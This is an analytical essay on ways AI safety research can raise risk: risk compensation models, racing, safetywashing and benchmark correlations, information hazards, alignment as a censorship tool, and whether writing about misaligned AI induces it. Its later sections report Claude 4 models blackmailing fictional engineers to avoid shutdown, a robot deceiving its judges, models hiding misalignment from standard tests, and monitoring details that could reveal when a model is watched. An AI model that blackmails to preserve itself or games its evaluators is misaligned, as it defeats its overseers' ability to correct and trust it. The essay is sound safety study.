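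To judge a company's effect on the race, it is useful to observe how its rivals respond. If a safety-minded developer delays a model and its competitors then take longer over their own tests, its presence restrains the race. If they fill the gap and win its customers, the delay has achieved little. Rivals' responses are just as informative when such a company releases a more capable model, since they may copy its precautions or merely bring their own release dates forward. Each event has several possible causes, so a handful won't settle much, but outsiders can at least record release dates and the lengths of test periods.

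The test of the employees' statement is whether a developer accepts a binding limit while it is ahead, since that requires a sacrifice that an endorsement doesn't.

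## Bolder deployment and false assurance

Safety research can also raise risk by making developers bolder. If a system becomes safer, its developer may release it more widely or move on sooner to a more powerful one, and the added danger can offset some or all of the gain. Taking more risk because a technology has become safer is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Several later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect, though the evidence for it is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series.

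Risk compensation can happen even when people judge the risk correctly. Drivers with better brakes may know exactly how much risk they add by going faster, and accept it to arrive sooner. False assurance, where people think a system is safer than it is, can make the problem worse.

### A developer that knows the risk

The economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of this in 2024. A single AI lab takes the amount of safety work, S, as given and chooses C, which represents how capable its system is and how widely the lab deploys it. (These are not the S and C of the ratio test.) The chance that humanity survives is e^(−C/S). It is 100% when C is zero and falls as C rises, but more slowly when there is more safety work.

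The lab's payoff is C + k if humanity survives and zero if it doesn't. Here k is how much better the people at the lab consider life without advanced AI than a catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises

(C + k) · e^(−C/S).

The derivative with respect to C is e^(−C/S) · [1 − (C + k)/S], which is zero when C + k = S. The lab therefore chooses C = S − k if S is larger than k. If S is smaller, even a little capability isn't worth the risk, and it chooses zero. Putting C = S − k into the survival function gives

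survival = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−1 + k/S).

When k is positive, more safety work makes k/S smaller, so the probability of survival falls. With k = 1, survival is certain at S = 1, but its probability drops to 0.61 at S = 2 and 0.47 at S = 4, and approaches 0.37 as S grows further. The lab is still better off by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89. Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming that makes carrots cheaper, which leads some shoppers to buy so many more carrots that they end up with fewer potatoes. Safety work similarly reduces the risk of adding capability, and the lab adds so much more that survival becomes less likely.

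The numbers depend heavily on the survival function. Trammell also considers 1 − C²/S, under which the first increases in capability are almost harmless. With k = 1, survival falls more gently, from 0.89 at S = 1 to 0.85 at S = 2 and 0.81 at S = 4. Under another of his functions, S/(C + S), the lab gains from every increase in C once S exceeds k. Unless something limits C, the lab raises capability indefinitely and survival falls towards zero. The direction is the same in all three cases, but none of them should be used to estimate a figure in microdooms.

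### What reverses the result

Three changes to the assumptions stop safety work from backfiring. The table shows the chance of survival under the original survival function.

| Assumption | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 | S = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, no limit on capability | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| k = 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| k = −1 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| k = 1, no gain from capability above C = 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
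| The lab has already chosen C = 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

If k is zero, the lab considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, and its response exactly cancels the safety work. If k is negative, it considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, so it takes enormous risks from the start, and extra safety work reduces them somewhat. Few people hold that view outright, but a lab that cares very little about the world without its product has a k close to zero, so safety work does little harm or good.

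The effect is U-shaped when there is a limit to the gains from capability. Trammell gives the example of aviation, where if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of accidents. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, because an airline has little to gain from flying recklessly. A racing driver, however, can win by going slightly faster, which may be why risk compensation is so strong in NASCAR.

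The effect on survival changes over time because developers need time to respond. If the lab has already settled on C = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78. When the lab chooses again, survival drops to 0.47. A researcher who sees no change in developers' behaviour a month after publishing a paper has therefore learned little about the paper's long-run effect.

A reader of Trammell's model objected that developers were not holding back much. The reader argued that if developers build and deploy whatever they can regardless of safety, safety work can't make them bolder, so it is purely beneficial. Trammell largely agreed about 2024 but expected this to change once systems offered enormous rewards along with large risks. Developers now hold back more, as OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's 14-day waiting period show. If a safety method made OpenAI confident enough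 to resume training sooner, that would be risk compensation, although the resumed training might also be safer.

### Competing developers

When there are several developers, each also has to consider what the others will do. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model in which competing companies trade safety against performance, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app. In the model, a safety breakthrough lets every company build either a safer system with the same performance or a higher-performing system at the old level of risk. A company that wants to beat its rivals has a reason to choose higher performance, and in some scenarios this competition eliminates the whole safety benefit.

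The result changes when companies are already at a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive. They can't convert a safety breakthrough into performance, so it reduces risk. Small safety advances may therefore achieve nothing until alignment becomes cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary, after which every advance helps. Modeling Cooperation accept the odd conclusion that safety research may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies already operate at the boundary. However, a safety advance that also leads researchers to push the boundary outward would cause some risk compensation even there.

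Trager and his colleagues found that a safety advance can raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation consider this highly unlikely in practice. Trammell, by contrast, thinks more than full compensation should be typical when k is positive and safety concerns keep capability far below what the lab would otherwise choose. One reason the conclusions differ may be how much developers in each model value a world without their product. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a related model of competition, developers value safety only because a disaster would cost them the returns to performance. This corresponds to k = 0 in Trammell's model, where compensation is exactly full.

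Who receives the safety advance matters too. Modeling Cooperation note that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk, as can helping a laggard when the leader is at the performance boundary. Behavioural evidence fits with the benefit of helping the leader. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. The experiment didn't test how people respond to safety improvements, but it suggests that a developer trying to catch up is most likely to use a safety gain to go faster.

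Safety advances could also determine whether firms race at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. A low risk of disaster sustains perpetual racing, while a high risk rules it out. Research that lowers the risk could therefore lead two cautious firms to start racing, and the extra speed might add more risk than the research removed. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, so research that helps rivals verify each other's progress should make restraint easier.

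### The dangerous valley

A developer can also deploy too early because it bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between two safe situations. If a system is very unsafe, even a selfish developer won't deploy it. If it is very safe, deployment does little harm. In between, deployment is worth the risk to the developer but not to society. A safety advance can move a system into this range.

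Suppose a developer gains 10 from a successful deployment and loses 100 in a catastrophe. It deploys when the risk is below about 9%. If society also gains 10 but loses 10,000, it should accept a risk of only 0.1%. Research that cuts the risk from 15% to 8% leads the developer to deploy, so the actual risk rises from zero to 8%, an increase of 80,000 microdooms. Further research that cuts the risk to 4% averts 40,000 microdooms.

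This assumes that nobody would have deployed the system at a 15% risk. If there was a 70% chance that this developer or a careless rival would have deployed it anyway, the expected risk without the research was 10.5%, so the research helps by cutting it to 8%, even though deployment is now certain. The research does harm only if the chance of deployment would otherwise have been below 8/15, or about 53%. With many developers of varying caution, that chance may be quite high.

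Much also depends on whether danger falls steadily as safety work accumulates. If it does, research that falls short of a full solution still reduces the damage from systems that people would have deployed anyway. But safety may be nearly all-or-nothing, because systems may behave well until they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, partial progress mostly removes the embarrassing failures that had kept a product off the market, and barely changes the risk of catastrophe. About the worst case for safety research is a hard problem that developers think is easy.

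The valley can also occur before public release. Guest and colleagues point out that capable systems might be dangerous even during training, so a safety advance could lead a developer to start a training run it would otherwise have avoided. They suggest licensing, under which a regulator could block deployments that carry more risk than society accepts. A binding limit on capability has the same effect as the cap in Trammell's model, since developers can't respond to better safety by increasing capability.

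### A shared picture of the risk

The reader who doubted that developers were holding back also argued more generally for safety research. When several developers can each deploy a dangerous system, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk is likely to go first. Research that helps them agree on the risk makes this less likely, even if it doesn't make the system safer.

Suppose the true risk is 20% and five developers will each deploy if their own estimate is below 10%. If their estimates scatter independently around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each developer has a 16% chance of going ahead, and there is a 58% chance that at least one does. Halving the scatter reduces that to 11%. (If all five made the same error, agreement would be no protection.)

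The reader thinks much of today's technical safety research has this benefit, including work that people don't classify as evaluation. For instance, a study of how a safety method fails helps developers estimate how much risk remains after they use it. Trammell welcomed this and replied that, if so, concern about risk compensation could be an argument for continuing to do research with this benefit.

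### An offset to the gross figure

An offset, λ, puts risk compensation into the arithmetic. It is the fraction of a contribution's direct benefit that developers' responses cancel. If the direct benefit is b microdooms, the net figure is

b(1 − λ).

At λ = 0, nobody changes their behaviour. At λ = 1, the response cancels the whole benefit, and above 1 the work increases risk overall. In Jurkovic's logarithmic model, a career averts 49 microdooms before this offset. The net figure is 34 at λ = 0.3, about 5 at λ = 0.9, and −10 at λ = 1.2.

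In Trammell's model, λ has an exact value for small additions to S. Holding C fixed, an extra unit of safety work raises survival in proportion to (S − k)/S². The lab responds by raising C by one unit, which lowers survival in proportion to 1/S. Dividing the second by the first gives

λ = S/(S − k).

With k = 1, this is 2 at S = 2 and 1.33 at S = 4. With k = 0 it is always 1, and with k = −1 it is 0.67 at S = 2. When a cap or an earlier decision fixes C, λ is zero.

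A delayed response lowers the average offset. If the dangerous period lasts two years and developers take six months to respond, the full benefit lasts for the first quarter of that period. Assuming the danger is equal throughout, an eventual offset of 1 averages 0.75. An eventual offset of 1.2 averages 0.9, so work that would have increased risk if developers had responded immediately instead reduces it slightly.

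Risk compensation offsets only the direct benefit, so a side harm, such as speeding up AI development, remains even if the whole benefit is lost. If a 49-microdoom career has 10 microdooms of side harm, it does net harm once λ exceeds 0.8. Someone who uses λ should also raise their sign probability to exclude risk compensation, or they will subtract its effect twice. The formula doesn't suit evaluations that only reveal a danger, because their whole benefit comes from changing what developers do. For these evaluations, b should be the effect of the changed behaviour.

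Nobody has measured λ for AI. Trammell thinks compensation is usually partial, because studies of safety measures in other fields tend to find some effect in the intended direction. That is a reason to start with an estimate below 1, but it's weak evidence about AI, where the rewards are much larger and the competition is fiercer.

The value should also differ between projects. Trammell recommends making systems safer at the capability level developers were going to deploy anyway, without making much more capable systems equally attractive. Modeling Cooperation likewise list safety insights that don't scale with performance among the kinds that reduce risk. But the most capable systems probably pose most of the existential risk, so making a weak system safer may have a very small b as well as a low λ.

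### When safety looks better than it is

In Trammell's model, developers can also misjudge the risk. Suppose the lab always believes there is twice as much safety work as there is, so it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4, compared with 0.61 and 0.47 if the lab judges safety work correctly. The lab is much too bold, but extra safety work lowers survival by the same proportion in both cases.

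Impressive research is more dangerous when developers overrate it than when they underrate it. If the lab overrates each improvement by more than the last, treating S as S², survival is still certain at S = 1 but drops to 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.02 at S = 4. If the lab instead treats S as the square root of S, survival never falls below 0.78, and it rises once S passes 4.

Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work can create such false confidence. A system may only appear to behave well. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A more capable system might deliberately behave well until its developer deployed it. Decision-makers may also assume that research has solved a whole problem when it has solved only part of it. A model that refuses to help with weapons based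 on viruses, for example, may still help with weapons based on other pathogens.

A method can also work on current systems and fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues think that Microsoft could have used existing methods to make its hostile Bing chatbot behave better, but that the world may be better off because it did not. The failure drew attention to alignment without causing much harm, whereas a well-behaved Bing might have led people to think the problem was under control.

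Safety-washing is the use of safety work to make a system or developer look safer than it is. A developer can use it to improve its reputation and avoid regulation or boycotts. Researchers can contribute without intending to, for example by publishing an honest result about a narrow problem that the developer then presents as evidence that the whole product is safe. Regulators who accept the claim may decide that a stricter rule is unnecessary. Guest and colleagues add that safety-washing makes it harder for society to reward good alignment work, because it becomes less clear which work is valuable.

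The harm in microdooms is the reduction in the chance that a safeguard is adopted, multiplied by the number of microdooms it would have prevented. If a rule would lower existential risk by one percentage point, a research programme that makes its adoption 0.1 percentage points less likely adds 10 microdooms. Making adoption half a percentage point less likely would cancel the benefit of a career that prevented 49 microdooms. But a developer that wants a reassuring paper can usually find another one, so only a fraction of this harm is due to any one researcher.

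### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting an improvement in capabilities as an advance in safety. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, make this easy. *Safetywashing* tested how far scores on safety benchmarks simply follow general ability.

They first combined results from 12 capability benchmarks into one capabilities score for each model, using principal component analysis to find the direction along which the results varied most. In 26 chat models, this direction accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the rank correlation between each safety score and the capabilities score. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rank the models identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.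 The results were broadly similar for 27 base models, which had not had chat training.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing capable systems | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of stated confidence | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
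| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, and by that standard TruthfulQA was as much a capability test as any of them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks followed general ability and computing power closely enough to allow safetywashing. A company could train a larger model and report better scores on these tests without doing any safety research. On the tests with strongly negative correlations, larger models scored as less safe, so greater capability doesn't necessarily mean less overall risk.

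A property can be important even when the correlation is high. A truthful model, for example, may well be safer than one that repeats misconceptions. But if developers will get more truthful models anyway as they scale up, a researcher who works on truthfulness has a smaller counterfactual effect. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

Their calculation also compares different models rather than testing a method on one model. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can fairly compare two calibration methods on the same model, for example. Across language models, however, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it combines calibration with the ability to answer correctly. Holding the model constant would prevent this confusion, but Ren and colleagues found that researchers often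 drop such precautions in later work. They cite Google DeepMind's use of a part of the BBQ bias benchmark that its creators had included only to test question answering.

### What later tests found

These correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, and the results of newer studies are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was among the most inclined to act dangerously, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly ranked, was much less inclined to do so. A model's inclinations may depend less on its general ability than its knowledge does, a distinction that Ren and colleagues had already suggested for tests of ethics.

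Whether a safety benchmark tracks general capability can depend on which of its scores is used. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model must decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. This second correlation was 0.85 on the first nine models, so a small sample would have been badly misleading.

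Another flaw in R-Judge's headline score is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690, higher than five of 21 real models that could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues also found that three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a task the agent completes, so the model may have come first partly because it was less able to complete the tasks.

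Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of the later tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, covering 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks said to measure similar things and checked whether the benchmarks in each group ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

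*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reached a compatible result with eight benchmarks and 134 models. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation in safety results, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests, which was almost unrelated to the ability underlying TruthfulQA scores. Strictness raised scores on tests with harmful requests but lowered them on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models refuse harmless ones.

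The later results make it less likely that a typical safety score just measures capability, but they make selective reporting a bigger worry. If three safety scores are unrelated, a model picked at random has an 88% chance of being in the top half on at least one of them, and its developer can report only that one. Researchers who create a benchmark can make this harder by stating what it doesn't measure and how strongly its scores correlate with capability, but they can't control which results a company publishes.

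### Would worse symptoms lead to a better cure?

Critics of RLHF argued that it might be better to withhold superficial fixes if they hide deeper problems. RLHF can teach a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad without removing harmful behaviour that looks fine.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano replies that withholding a shallow fix doesn't force anyone to find a deeper one. Companies that run into a problem RLHF can solve will adopt it later, and until then they can use cruder fixes for most of the same problems. He also denies that RLHF hides problems from researchers, since they can still train models without it. He thinks it makes the important failures easier to study, because researchers can watch a model learn to mislead or overpower the people judging it.

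The reply is persuasive about engineers, who want a working product and will use whatever fix is easiest. It is less convincing about the public and regulators, who learn about AI largely from visible failures. Microsoft's chatbot drew attention to alignment even though it didn't force anyone to solve the problem. Still, companies have good reason to fix embarrassing failures quickly, so withholding research would probably lead to only a short period of extra concern. It would also result in worse-behaved systems and less experience with the method's limits.

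Christiano doesn't defend all work on RLHF. He wants researchers to explain which important failure each project addresses. Such explanations would also help against safetywashing, which Ren and colleagues attribute partly to habits within research. People often treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it.

### Crowding out other safety work

Safety research can also replace better safety research. In the simplest case, governments and foundations fund work that developers would have done anyway. Guest and colleagues warn that this may happen because companies already pay for alignment work that makes their products more useful. The developers can then spend the money they save on something else.

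If a foundation pays for one year of safety research that a company would otherwise have funded, and the company hires an average capabilities researcher instead, the grant has no safety benefit. At the earlier illustrative figure of one microdoom per capabilities researcher-year, it raises risk by one microdoom. A company is more likely to have funded work such as stopping a chatbot from making racist remarks, because it gets most of the benefit itself. It has little reason to pay for theoretical work on systems that don't exist yet, since any company could use the results.

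Crowding out within the safety field is harder to see. Ren and colleagues give a reason to share Dickens's worry about long-term research. They argue that researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, and leave those that will go away. But it's hard to predict which problems will remain, and basic solutions can also help researchers study harder problems, as Christiano hoped RLHF would.

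When a researcher picks the less valuable of two projects, the loss already shows up as a smaller benefit. Crowding out adds a harm only when the choice affects other people. Suppose a popular new benchmark draws 20 researchers into a year of work worth 0.1 microdooms each, when they would otherwise have done work worth 0.36 each, the calculator's figure for an average researcher-year. The loss is about 5 microdooms, which the benchmark's creator should subtract from whatever good the benchmark does. If the same 20 people would otherwise have worked on something harmless outside safety, the benchmark has added 2 microdooms of benefit.

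## Hazardous publications and hazardous tests

A safety researcher can also raise risk by publishing something true. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false claims, so false assurance about a system's safety is a separate problem.

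A data hazard is specific information, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea, such as the knowledge that something is possible, which may be enough for a capable group to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when the facts are already public and pointing out which of them matter causes harm. Someone who wants to do damage has countless options to search through, and defenders who publish their worst weaknesses narrow the search. Bostrom therefore thinks studying existential risk may do more harm than good, though he would like to believe that it helps on balance.

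Safety publications can cause harm through three kinds of reader. A developer may learn from a paper how to build more capable systems, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. Someone with bad intentions may learn how to misuse a system. Later AI models may train on the text and learn from it how AI systems are supposed to behave.

### The price of a disclosure

The expected harm of a disclosure is

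probability of the disclosure × harm if it happens × share of the harm that would not have occurred anyway.

Suppose a paper has a 2% chance of revealing a shortcut that brings powerful AI forward by 30 days. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, losing those 30 days adds 822 microdooms. If half of the acceleration would have happened anyway, the expected harm is about 8 microdooms. Even with a 0.1% chance of revealing the shortcut, the expected harm is 0.4 microdooms, slightly more than the 0.36 that an average researcher-year averts in the 2026 calculator. If an estimated timeline shift already includes such rare shortcuts, adding this harm would count it twice.

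The last factor is easy to set too low or too high. Researchers sometimes treat it as zero because the information is already public, even though an attention hazard can do harm by making public information more noticeable. An estimate can also be too high, since withheld ideas leak and other people have them independently. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise it, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the idea is valuable.

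Besides publishing a result or withholding it, researchers can share it with a limited group. Guest and colleagues suggest giving some dual-use findings only to groups working to reduce AI risk, and think national AI safety institutes could arrange this. If limited sharing keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the chance of harm, it may be better than publishing, even for a result that passes the ratio test.

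### Alignment methods in a censor's hands

The techniques that make a model refuse to help build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment research is therefore giving censors and propagandists ever better tools.

Developers can control a model at several stages. Before training, a developer can filter the data, which takes a lot of money and expertise but changes what the model learns. After the initial training, the developer can reward preferred answers or train the model to follow written principles. Once the model is in use, the developer can add hidden instructions or block certain outputs. These controls are the most superficial, but they are cheap and take effect immediately.

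Ball and Hackemann cite reports of misuse at every stage. In China, companies filter out politically sensitive material before training. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also count as misuse the changes Elon Musk's company made to its chatbot Grok to bring it closer to his political views.

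It is less clear how much of this depends on alignment research. A government can ban a foreign model outright, an objection that Ball and Hackemann discuss, and writing hidden instructions takes little expertise. But hidden instructions are imprecise. Grok praised Hitler after its developers told it to be more "politically incorrect". Better alignment methods would give a censor finer control with fewer embarrassing side effects.

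Research on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, may help censors most directly. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that jailbreaks are insurance for freedom, like software for getting around internet blocks. A method that makes refusals impossible to bypass protects the public from terrorists, but in some countries it also protects the government from its critics.

Guest and colleagues call the general difficulty the "bad principal problem". The principal is the actor whose intentions the system follows. If that actor wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes the misuse easier. It also makes the system less prone to accidents, so a malicious principal will be more willing to use it. The problem doesn't arise when the principal is a well-meaning developer and one of its users wants to do harm, because a better-aligned system is more likely to refuse.

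Censorship belongs in a microdoom figure only to the extent that it makes a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future more likely, for example by helping a totalitarian government entrench itself. Most censorship is not an existential catastrophe, however bad it is for the people who live under it. Suppose such a loss of control accounts for one percentage point of existential risk, and modern alignment methods make it a tenth more likely. They then add 1,000 microdooms. If governments could get 90% of the same control with cruder methods, alignment methods add only 100, or about 0.09 for each of 1,100 researchers. Someone who works on making refusals harder to bypass should assume a larger share.

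Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because unaligned systems also do serious harm. They call for outside audits, more competition between models, and benchmarks that detect censorship without the developer's cooperation. Guest and colleagues put more weight on keeping powerful systems away from malicious actors by controlling large computing clusters, improving security, and limiting the open release of the most powerful models. They note that anyone with a copy of a model's internal parameters could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars. An individual researcher can't carry out most of these measures, and mainly has influence over which methods to improve and whom to share them with.

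### Does writing about misaligned AI produce it?

Language models learn from internet text, including stories about murderous computers and papers on how AI might deceive its makers. A model that learns from this text that AI assistants scheme might scheme when told it is an AI assistant. If so, the safety field's own writing could be causing the behavior the field wants to prevent.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text without documents about AI, which had made up about 9% of the main training data. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes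 situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios drawn from writing about AI safety, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. It had generated matching artificial documents for 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effects carried over.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
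|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose the misaligned action less often, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have some effect. But the filter removed news, science fiction and general discussion as well as safety research, so the 14-point drop in the first column can't be attributed to safety research alone. The extra text about misaligned AI had a small effect, and none on the held-back scenarios. Adding stories of well-behaved AI helped far more than removing the bad examples.

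If the effect is proportional to length, a paper of 15,000 tokens accounts for roughly less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of misaligned choices, in both the filtered model and the one with added misalignment text. If a 25% risk of catastrophe rose and fell in proportion to the share of misaligned choices, which is a very generous assumption, the paper would add between 0.03 and 0.09 microdooms. Leading developers train on far more text, which dilutes the effect of a single paper, although a famous one may appear in the data many times in quotations and summaries.

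### Does later training remove the effect?

Many people who doubt that doom stories matter expect post-training to override whatever a model absorbed about AI from the internet. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach the model to behave as an assistant.

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on which of two answers is better. This reduced the differences between the models but did not eliminate them. The benefit of good examples persisted: even when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose initial training included text about aligned AI. The bad examples did no lasting harm in the main experiment, where the model with extra misalignment text ended up better behaved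 than the one with ordinary text. One possible reason is that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. However, some of the harm persisted when the team added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training.

These tests were limited because the scenarios were short multiple-choice questions, the team could not afford to repeat each run, and the post-training was much simpler than what leading developers use. Its safety examples also dealt mostly with harmful user requests and hardly covered deception or power-seeking, so it was not a strong test of what post-training can do.

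Evidence from commercial models supports the same conclusion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when a model had to act on its own in an unfamiliar situation, it relied on what it had learned about AI from its original training data. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning.

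Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely got its expectations from science fiction. In a statement on X, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic more broadly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiment showed that good stories help, but that doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem. Neither account singles out safety papers.

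Well-chosen later training nearly removed the measured behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the average misbehaviour rate on three tests from 22% to around 1% by training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests also lowered the rate, but it improved behaviour less reliably in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not.

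Other experiments suggest that a model can score well on safety tests and still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, one of them looked aligned in standard tests but still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of eight questions when its instructions resembled a coding task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which ordinary safety training made a model behave well in chats, but misalignment persisted in tasks where the model acted on its own. In both cases the misalignment came from what developers had trained the models to do, so these results are stronger evidence of the limits of later training than of the danger of writing.

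On this evidence, a researcher has little reason to avoid writing about how AI could go wrong. One more paper has a small effect, later training removes at least part of it, and developers can counter it by adding good examples. Technical details are a better reason for caution, because models can learn from them too. Tice and colleagues point out that descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when someone is watching. They suggest that developers filter such material out of the training data, which would be easier if researchers labelled it.

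### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every researcher is careful, a large field may release something dangerous. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each relies only on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than is best, because only one person has to overestimate its value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is likely to have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

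Suppose n people have had the same hazardous idea, and each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging and releasing it. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and one more person adds 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ to that chance. The table assumes that a release would add 1,000 microdooms.

| People who have the idea | Chance that someone releases it | Added by one more person | Expected harm from the group | Expected harm from one more person |
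|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.6 points | 395 | 6 |
| 350 | 97% | 0.03 points | 970 | 0.3 |
| 1,100 | 99.998% | 0.00002 points | 1,000 | 0.0002 |

Each hire adds to the field's harm, but by less than the one before. Dividing 970 microdooms by 350 people gives an average of 2.8, about nine times the 0.3 that the next person adds. The formula for counterfactual harm also gives 0.3. With 350 others who might release the idea, there is a 3% chance that none of them does, so 3% of the harm is counterfactual, and 1% × 1,000 × 3% is 0.3.

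The small figures in the last column assume that everyone has the same idea. A newcomer with a hazardous idea that nobody else would have had adds the full 1% × 1,000, or 10 microdooms, however large the field is. The figures therefore suit someone who works on a crowded problem much better than someone with an unusual research programme. A release may also do more harm if it happens earlier, even when it was bound to happen eventually.

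Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position hold back. A mild version would be to consult one colleague. If each of 350 people releases the idea only when an independent colleague makes the same mistake, the chance of a release drops from 97% to about 3.4%. Real colleagues share assumptions and read the same papers, so the chance would drop by less. Asking someone from a different research group would help more than asking a close collaborator.

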